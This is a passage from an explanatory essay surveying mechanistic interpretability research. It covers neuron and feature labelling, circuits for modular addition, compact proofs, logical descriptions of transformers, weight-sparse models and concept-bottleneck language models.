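The most encouraging recent result comes from Tigges and colleagues, who zeroed most of the expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and measured a 2.9% rise in loss. If the original loss was 2.0, the scaling law would imply that the pruned model performs like one trained with about a third of the compute. If it was 2.5, the figure would be 57%. Either would be a clear improvement on the 10% for GPT-4, especially since Tigges and colleagues pruned every pass through the network, while OpenAI replaced only one layer's activations.

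The two tests aren't equivalent, though. OpenAI replaced the activations with an approximation built from features, while Goodfire kept the strongest real activations and left the attention layers unchanged. inneratom-ai found that, in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens the router had sent them. When they sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. In those models, much of the separation between meanings comes from the router, which a list of neuron labels would leave out. They haven't yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

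Keeping the right neurons is also much easier than explaining them. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* describes a stricter test. If all of an autoencoder's features had good labels, a language model could use the labels to predict each feature's strength on a new text. The network should then behave almost as before when those predictions replace the real values. Researchers could eventually rewrite the whole model this way. Paulo and Belrose tried the method on one MLP layer in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025). The loss rose about as much as if they had replaced the layer's output with zeros.

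Goodfire's descriptions did far better, but each covered only one neuron's strong activations. Small errors in thousands of descriptions could still add up to a large error. These results also come from open models, and as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the same techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

### What the reconstructions miss

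An autoencoder's errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size, so researchers can't treat them as harmless noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations. The unpredictable part seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable part, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse, but it still caused its full share of the rise in loss. This suggests that larger dictionaries alone won't fix the problem. A better method of choosing the features' strengths reduced the unpredictable error only very slightly, while using features from earlier layers helped more.

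Some of what the model represents may not suit a sparse dictionary. The sparsity penalty applies whenever a feature is active, which works well for a concept like Colorado that rarely appears in text, but badly for information the model needs on almost every token, such as its position in the text.

Other representations are curved. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out, for example, which day comes three days after Tuesday. In an idealised version, day $d$ is the point

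$$\left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

so adding three days is a rotation by three-sevenths of a turn. An autoencoder could describe the same seven points with seven separate features, one for each day. It would have no reconstruction error, but a reader who saw only "Tuesday" and "Friday" in the trace would miss the method that connects them.

A trace can also miss a behaviour that depends on many weak contributions. Suppose a feature gets 2 units of input from one source and 0.001 from each of 5,000 others. The weak sources contribute 5 units in total, but a graph that keeps only strong links shows just the 2 units from the strong source. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the contributions were readable despite their number. Quanta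 Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes alter its knowledge of that concept by changing a different place. Finding one location for a fact therefore doesn't show that researchers have found everything the model uses to recall it.

Long prompts make all of this harder. Each attention head scores every position against itself and all earlier ones, giving $n(n+1)/2$ scores for a prompt of $n$ tokens. That is 5,050 scores per head for 100 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000, even before splitting the scores into pairs of features. Autoencoders can also fail on texts longer than those they trained on. One trained on 128-token passages kept the model's loss fairly low up to about 200 tokens, but did much worse beyond that.

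### Hilton's 0.01%

In October 2026, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The summary gives no unit or calculation for the figure, so it is safer to treat it as an expert's judgement than as a measurement.

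A figure that low could be correct even if most neurons are readable, provided it counts something else, such as the connections between them. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons in 62 layers. Each neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, which makes roughly 870 billion possible connections. If researchers labelled 90% of the neurons and explained 10 million connections, they would still have explained only about 0.001% of the possible connections. That is a harsh measure, because most of the possible connections probably do nothing useful. But nobody knows how many of them matter, so there is no obviously fair total to use instead.

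The figure also depends on what counts as understanding, and Hilton's organisation, ARC, sets a very demanding standard. According to Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to reduce the estimate. The method is meant to work even if nobody has ever seen the model fail. Knowing that a neuron fires for "Colorado" is of little help with that, though it might be very useful to someone who wants to know why a model mentioned Denver.

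Most neurons could have one main job, as Cammarata says, even if researchers understand almost nothing about the network as a whole, as Hilton says. The two still disagree about how much the readable neurons help. Cammarata expects them to allow rapid progress, with AI agents running experiments directly on the network. That would require researchers to combine their labels for individual neurons into accurate predictions of what the model will do, including on inputs unlike those used to write the labels.

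### An inventory

Fully understanding a model's mechanisms was for years the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which has now turned to nearer-term work, according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Nobody has achieved it for a large language model. What researchers do have varies a lot from one part of the problem to another:

| Part of the problem | Recovered so far | Still missing |
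|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Short descriptions of what most of them do when strongly active, in several open models | Weak activations, and descriptions good enough to replace whole layers |
| Activations | Dictionaries with millions of readable features | The structured error, and a way to describe curved or constantly active representations |
| Links on one prompt | The main influences behind some short answers, confirmed by interventions | Many attention patterns, many weak links, and most long prompts |
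| Rules that hold across prompts | Much of how one model adds two-digit numbers | Rules for nearly all other abilities |
| Facts | Many of the neurons that help to recall particular facts | A way to tell when the list is complete |
| Weights | A split of one 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 simple parts | An equally thorough split of a large model |
| Whole networks | A tested account of each step in a small network that solves logic puzzles | A readable program that performs as well as a large language model |

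## Whether a network's computation has a short symbolic description

Nobody has written a readable program that performs as well as a large language model, but there is a simple argument that some symbolic version of every such model exists. A network running on a digital computer performs a finite computation on ones and zeros. Every step can be built from "and", "or" and "not", so a program could in principle write out the whole network as logic.

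Suppose a neuron has two inputs, a and b, that are each 0 or 1 and have a weight of 1. If it outputs 1 only when their sum is above 1.5, both inputs must be 1, so it computes "a and b". With a threshold of 0.5, it computes "a or b". Real activations have more than one bit, and multiplying two of them takes hundreds of logical operations, but the translation into logic works the same way.

The argument is sound, but the description it produces is the log of every multiplication rewritten in a different, longer notation. The argument shows that a faithful and complete description exists, but not that anyone could read it.

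### Transformers as formulas

The simple argument gives a separate formula for each length of text, because a longer text needs more operations. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved the stronger result that one formula can cover texts of every length.

Their formulas use first-order logic, which has the quantifiers "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). Here the quantifiers range over positions in the text. For example, this formula is true if the letter a is somewhere followed directly by b:

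$$\exists i\,[\,a(i) \land b(i+1)\,]$$

Merrill and Sabharwal add a majority quantifier, M, which means "for at least half of the positions". With it, a short formula can pick out strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i)\ \land\ \mathsf{M}j.\,b(j)\ \land\ \lnot\exists k,\ell.\,(a(k) \land b(\ell) \land \ell < k)$$

First-order logic with an added "at least half" quantifier can express the rule that at least half the letters in a string are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a. The string aaaabbbb passes, but aaabbbbb fails because it has too few a's, and baaaabbb fails because it starts with a b. The extra quantifier is needed to describe transformers because an attention head can average over many positions at once. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), plain first-order logic is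 enough to describe transformers with "hard" attention, a simplified kind in which a head selects only its best match, but not those with ordinary attention.

The theorem assumes that the number of bits in each activation can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. With a fixed number of bits, if a head spread its attention evenly over a long enough text, all its attention weights would round to zero. In practice this limit is high, since ordinary 16-bit numbers let a head spread its attention evenly over about 100 million tokens.

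Merrill and Sabharwal prove the theorem by treating the transformer as a graph of operations whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the text. They replace each operation with a small circuit of gates that count how many of their inputs are 1, then use a 1990 result that sufficiently regular circuits of this kind are equivalent to formulas with majority quantifiers. The proof covers a single pass through the network, so it doesn't apply when the model feeds its own output back in, as it does when writing an answer longer than one token.

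Merrill and Sabharwal think their result challenges the idea of a rigid divide between symbolic and neural models. They also suggest that such formulas could be easier to interpret than a network's layers, because each part of a formula is a condition on the text. But a translation can explain little. By one of their corollaries, for any input there are whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $i$, each definable in first-order logic, such that the transformer's yes-or-no answer is the $i$-th binary digit of $a/b$ after rounding down to a whole number. Showing a loan applicant this division would not explain why a model had refused the loan.

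They left translating real transformers to future work. We can get some idea of the formula's possible length by counting. A model with $N$ weights of 16 bits each has $2^{16N}$ possible settings, but there are fewer than $2^L$ descriptions shorter than $L$ bits. Unless a great many settings compute the same function, most settings have no description much shorter than the list of weights. For 100 billion weights, that list would fill about 67 million pages.

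This applies to a typical setting of the weights, but training doesn't pick weights at random. A trained network that has learned something regular may have a much shorter description, as happens in at least one well-studied case.

### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It has more than 200,000 weights, but a single line describes its output well:

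$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

Here $c$ is a possible answer, and the five values of $k$ are frequencies that the network learned during training. The network outputs the $c$ with the highest score.

Each frequency works like a clock hand. At frequency 14, the number 1 turns the hand by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. Ignoring complete turns, 100 leaves the hand at 140.2° and 50 leaves it at 70.1°. Adding these angles gives 210.3°, which is where 37 leaves the hand. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

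A network stores a hand's position as a cosine and a sine. To add two angles, it needs the identities from school trigonometry, with $w = 2\pi k/113$:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

One hand is not enough to identify the answer reliably. The next table gives the contribution of each frequency to three possible answers to 100 + 50, with every $\alpha_k$ set to 1 for simplicity:

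| Frequency | 37 (correct) | 38 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 barely distinguishes 45 from 37, but frequency 35 rules it out. The best wrong answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues found that the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the network's departures from the formula were mostly noise. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. In the MLP layer, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple function of a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with their functions raised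 the loss by only 3%.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. It then gradually built the trigonometric mechanism, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low and jumped only when training removed the memorised answers. While the network was building the mechanism, a short description would have covered only part of what it was doing. The researchers found that the network learned to generalise only with some form of regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

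### Clocks and pizzas

Later work has disputed the middle steps of this account. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and concluded that some use a different algorithm. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

A Pizza network doesn't add the angles. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the circle the point is in. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 = 4, and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock. For 10 + 6, which also comes to 4, the midpoint lies towards 8 o'clock, at the other end of the same line through the centre. The method fails for 11 + 5, because those numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre itself. The formula for the midpoint's horizontal position explains why:

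$$\frac{\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The last factor depends on the sum, as it should, but the factor before it depends on the difference and shrinks to zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

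Zhong and colleagues studied one network with ordinary attention and one whose heads always attended equally to both numbers. After they isolated a single circle in the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula for 75%. They concluded that small changes in a network's design can cause it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree. They analysed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at groups of neurons with the same frequency instead of single neurons. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a disc, as the Pizza method predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave almost the same result with either kind of attention. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't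 arise naturally in practice.

A more abstract description may cover all of these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that look similar at that frequency, and only the right answer is in every set. This is how the table above rules out 45. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found periodic features in a very different network, an image generator trained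 to add pictured numbers.

In all of these accounts, the network starts by representing the numbers on circles and ends by combining several frequencies. The dispute is about the steps in between, and it arose even though Nanda and colleagues had supported their account with careful ablations.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring how much a description of a network explains by using it to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input also proves this, but the proof is very long. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove a nearly as high accuracy with far less calculation.

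They tested this on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so even if the two largest numbers are 40 and 41, the 41 gets more than three times as much as the 40.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
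|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

Splitting the network into its paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by under five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee quickly, because a proof must assume the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained. If ten unexplained parts can each shift a score by up to 0.1, their effects may nearly cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't include the reason must allow for a total shift of 1. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero for networks that are nearly always right. Gross and colleagues identify the compounding of these small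 errors as a key obstacle, and it would presumably be worse in a network with many layers.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations from any other method, because an explanation must be both accurate and simple to do well. The test is also much harder to pass by luck than an average over sample inputs. Its main drawback has been that researchers had to construct a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines, so far only in principle, how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features across several layers at once. The same paper notes that a more detailed account of networks trained on other algebraic operations, published in 2025, had already given tighter guarantees with proofs of the same length.

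### Algorithms and rules of thumb in language models

Modular addition has a compact solution that a network can find, but much of what language models do may not. Even on ordinary arithmetic, it isn't clear that language models use a compact solution.

In "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit that four language models, including Llama 3 8B, use for simple arithmetic. About 1.5% of the neurons in the later MLP layers did most of the computation, and many of these followed narrow rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to the size of one operand or to a remainder. For 226 − 68, several such rules each raise the scores of a set of answers, and 158 ends up with the highest score. The researchers called this mechanism a "bag of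 heuristics". Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a question reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other important neurons.

If this is right, the shortest description of a model's arithmetic may be little more than a long list of rules. A trace of one subtraction could still be brief, because only a few rules apply to it.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark took a different view in "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" (2025). They studied three models of similar size and found that each represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by combining these circles, much as the Clock algorithm does, although they couldn't establish exactly how the MLP neurons do this.

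The two findings may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but it is also what one would expect from a wave with a period of 10. The neurons that McCracken and colleagues studied also look like rules of thumb individually, and make up an algorithm only when taken together. Haiku's addition, with one path for the rough size and another for the last digit, fits either description. Both teams studied small numbers, so their results can't settle the question. Much longer numbers would be a better test, because a general algorithm should keep working where a collection of special cases fails.

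The best evidence for symbol-like processing in large models comes from a task with no arithmetic. In "Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2025), Yukang Yang and colleagues gave models sequences such as "red cup red, sky dog sky, map tin", where the next word should be "map". They used arbitrary words, so a model couldn't rely on having seen the sequences before. They identified three groups of attention heads:

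| Heads | Layers | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | Represent each word by its role, such as "first in its group" |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | Predict which role comes next |
| Retrieval heads | Late | Find the word with that role and output it |

The researchers copied activations between prompts that used the same words in different roles. This tended to move the model towards the answer that fit the copied roles. They looked for the mechanism in 13 open models from four families and found good evidence in three, with weaker evidence in the oldest, GPT-2.

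This is a short rule that applies to any words, unlike a list of memorised cases. But the researchers chose a task that has such a rule, so the result shows that large models can learn mechanisms of this kind, not how much of their ordinary work depends on them.

### The difficulty of finding the shortest circuit

A short description may exist and still be very hard to find. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are $2^{144}$ possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³, too many for any computer to test. In "The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability" (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search problem, including finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network, are NP-hard or worse. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve such problems quickly in every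 case. Many of these problems stay hard even if the network is shallow or an approximate answer is enough.

These worst-case results show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but those networks may look nothing like the ones that training produces. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once is also NP-hard, yet Heule and colleagues' solver settled the Pythagorean triples problem, which involves thousands of variables.

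One easier goal is to find a circuit that works but stops working if a particular part is removed, which Adolfi and colleagues show can be done quickly. Suppose a researcher deletes a network's parts one by one in any order. The complete network works and the empty one doesn't, so some single deletion must break it, and the circuit just before that deletion meets the goal. By repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, the researcher could find such a deletion among a million parts in about 20 tests. The circuit may contain many unnecessary parts, however, so it may not be short.

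### Exact and approximate descriptions

Philosophers and cognitive scientists debated whether networks have symbolic descriptions long before language models existed. In "On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism" (1988), Paul Smolensky argued that a network can be described exactly in terms of its units but only approximately in terms of concepts and rules. He compared the two levels to quantum and Newtonian physics. One of his examples was a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it behaves as if it were applying Ohm's law. With less time or an inconsistent question, its answers depart from the law, because the network contains only many weak constraints that together usually produce answers consistent with it.

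Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn took the opposing side in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988). They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that builds thoughts from symbols explains this, since the same parts and rules of combination produce both. A network that merely associates patterns might learn one and not the other. They argued that if a network reliably has this ability, it must be implementing a symbol system, so the symbolic account is the correct theory of how it thinks and the network is only the hardware.

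Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing with Smolensky about human minds, but trained networks now provide some evidence. The attention heads that Yang and colleagues studied keep a word's role separate from the word itself, as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must. However, the networks that researchers understand best fit Smolensky's view that symbolic descriptions are only approximate. The cosine formula for addition modulo 113 leaves 5% of the variation unexplained, and in the compact proofs, the gap between 99.9% and 70.2% comes partly from relying on an approximate account. MYCIN's rules describe the program exactly because programmers built it to execute them. The 2-SAT network also has clear steps, but each has an error rate.

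An approximate description is often good enough, as Newtonian physics is for building bridges, but it is least reliable in unusual cases.

This assumes that people could understand the concepts in a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that they might not, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a network's behaviour but that no explanation could make intelligible to people. If a network relied heavily on such concepts, interpretability would fail however good its methods were.

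Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that this doesn't happen, and call their conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. They model the principle on the theory of computation, where any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. They give no argument that the principle is true and leave it to others to define the class of complexity, but they do argue that interpretability needs at least the weak form.

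Grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's chess concepts, which is mildly encouraging evidence for it. But the strong form allows people as much time as they need, plus notes, tools and good explanations. It could therefore be true of a language model whose explanation took a thousand years to read, even though that model would fail the test of brevity.

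## Networks trained to be easier to trace

Most of the networks discussed so far learned only to make good predictions, and researchers then tried to work out how the networks made them. Researchers can instead make traceability a goal of training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to train language models that think in "simpler, more traceable steps".

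### Removing nearly all the connections

In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, so anyone who wants to know what drives a neuron must consider thousands of weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code with nearly all weights held at zero. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and zeroed the rest. They gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one weight in 1,000 left. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

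They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The nodes of these circuits are very small: a single neuron, or a single number that a layer reads, writes or uses in attention. Each node gets an adjustable score. If the score is positive, the node stays in the circuit, and otherwise the program applies mean ablation to it. The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the scores, to minimise

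$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

where $c$ sets the price of a node. The researchers usually required a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

### A circuit for quotation marks

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Given the unfinished code `print('hello`, it works like this:

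1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. The last token supplies a query that is always positive, so the head attends to the position with the largest key, which is the opening mark.
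4. The head copies the value from there. A negative value makes the model write a single mark, and a positive one a double mark.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the query-key score is 5 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for each of ten other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or about 94%, of the head's attention. If its value is −1 and the other values are 0, the head outputs −0.94 and the model closes the string with a single quotation mark.

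This is close to a rule a programmer might have written. It also explains why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out. The two neurons and the head's key and value have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A single neuron in a dense model of the usual width for these experiments would have about 4,000. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that people could find such circuits by following the connections, without choosing a task first. But some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training text.

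### Circuit size and its price

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of a dense model that predicts code equally well. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them fully by hand, which took about a day per circuit.

A circuit for closing nested lists was harder to trace. It estimates whether the code is inside one pair of brackets or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. Commenting on leogao's (2025) forum post of the same title, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions.

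Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because Nvidia's H100 chip does about 16 times as much arithmetic per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers as when it does anything else, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

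For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because there are more places to put each connection and each neuron has fewer connections. The trade-off therefore becomes less severe with size, at least over the range tested. Keeping models interpretable was difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has.

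### Whether the small circuits are real

The bracket circuit relies on the average number of open brackets per token, which suggests a way to test it. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 50 average only 0.04, less than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10. A model that relies on this average should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than its score on its own task, because the prediction was about the whole model, on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

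The other evidence is weaker. Removing a circuit from the model ruined its performance on the task, as it should have. But mean ablation, which replaces the activation of every node outside the circuit with its average, is a fairly gentle test. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much harder to get circuits that still worked when those activations were resampled instead.

Drori (2026) reproduced their approach in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and raised the concern that the circuits may not reflect how the network actually computes. One argument in the discussion of that post is that similar searches can find parts that perform well on vision tasks even inside a network with random weights, so the search may be building a circuit rather than finding one. A commenter replied that if you sort through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal, you will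 eventually find one that works as a screw, but that doesn't mean real screws tell you nothing about their purpose. That seems fair, but a small circuit with a good score still needs further support, such as the prediction about long lists.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of searching for circuits. They deleted a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to pick out such places. One weight mattered around words like "called" and "shouted". They then restored the weight only at the places the program picked out. To count as a good description, the program had to apply to at most half of the text, and restoring the weight at those places had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it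 everywhere else could undo no more than 25%.

| Model | Weights that passed on one new text | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are zero. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same simple stories. Sparsity clearly helped, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. But most of the nonzero weights have no short description that holds up on new text, and the descriptions, like most labels for neurons, leave out what the weight does.

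### Bridges to a dense model

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also includes hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. These runs are trained to match the dense model's output.

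To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model code containing a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the channel that tracks the type of quotation mark to the value it would have for a single one, then translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change, from the value for a line beginning with "return" to the value for one beginning with "while", made it somewhat more likely to end the line with a colon. These experiments show that a bridge can find a direction in the dense model that controls its output, but not that the dense model produces that output by the same steps as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

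*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) takes a more direct approach, splitting a dense model's own weights into sparse parts.

### A layer of named concepts

Another way to make a network legible is to make it express its conclusions in words people have chosen, while leaving its connections alone. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then calculates its answer from those alone. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, notes that accuracy suffers if the set lacks something the task needs. This is a serious problem for language, where almost any concept might be needed.

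The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Its developers compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model also learns about three times as many "unknown" concepts, for patterns that the library doesn't cover.

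Steerling is mostly an ordinary transformer, except that it fills in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the list of numbers $h$ at each position into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{score}(y) = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of the directions for known concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the same kind of sum for unknown concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. $W_y$ is the list of weights for the output token $y$. The final version uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, so a reader can see how much each concept added to an output token's score.

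These contributions always add up exactly, but only because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, like the error term in an attribution graph. The size of the remainder therefore matters. Madsen and colleagues compare the absolute sizes of the three contributions. If known concepts contributed 3 to a score, unknown concepts 4 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share would be 7/8, or 87.5%. Steerling's average share is 87.6%, rising to 89.3% after training to follow instructions. This share combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the score comes from concepts in the library.

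The concept layer also explains only the last step. If the model answered "Austin" to the question about Dallas, a reader might see that a concept such as "Texas" contributed, but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas, because that happens in the ordinary layers below. Madsen and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the whole model is understandable.

### What the concept layer costs

Removing the remainder would force every prediction through the concepts, but the developers kept it. When they tried removing it in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

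With the remainder included, the penalty appears to be much smaller. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing budgets, and concluded that the layer adds a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. The comparison is hard to interpret at the smallest budgets, where the concept layer makes up as much as 89% of a model's parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling.

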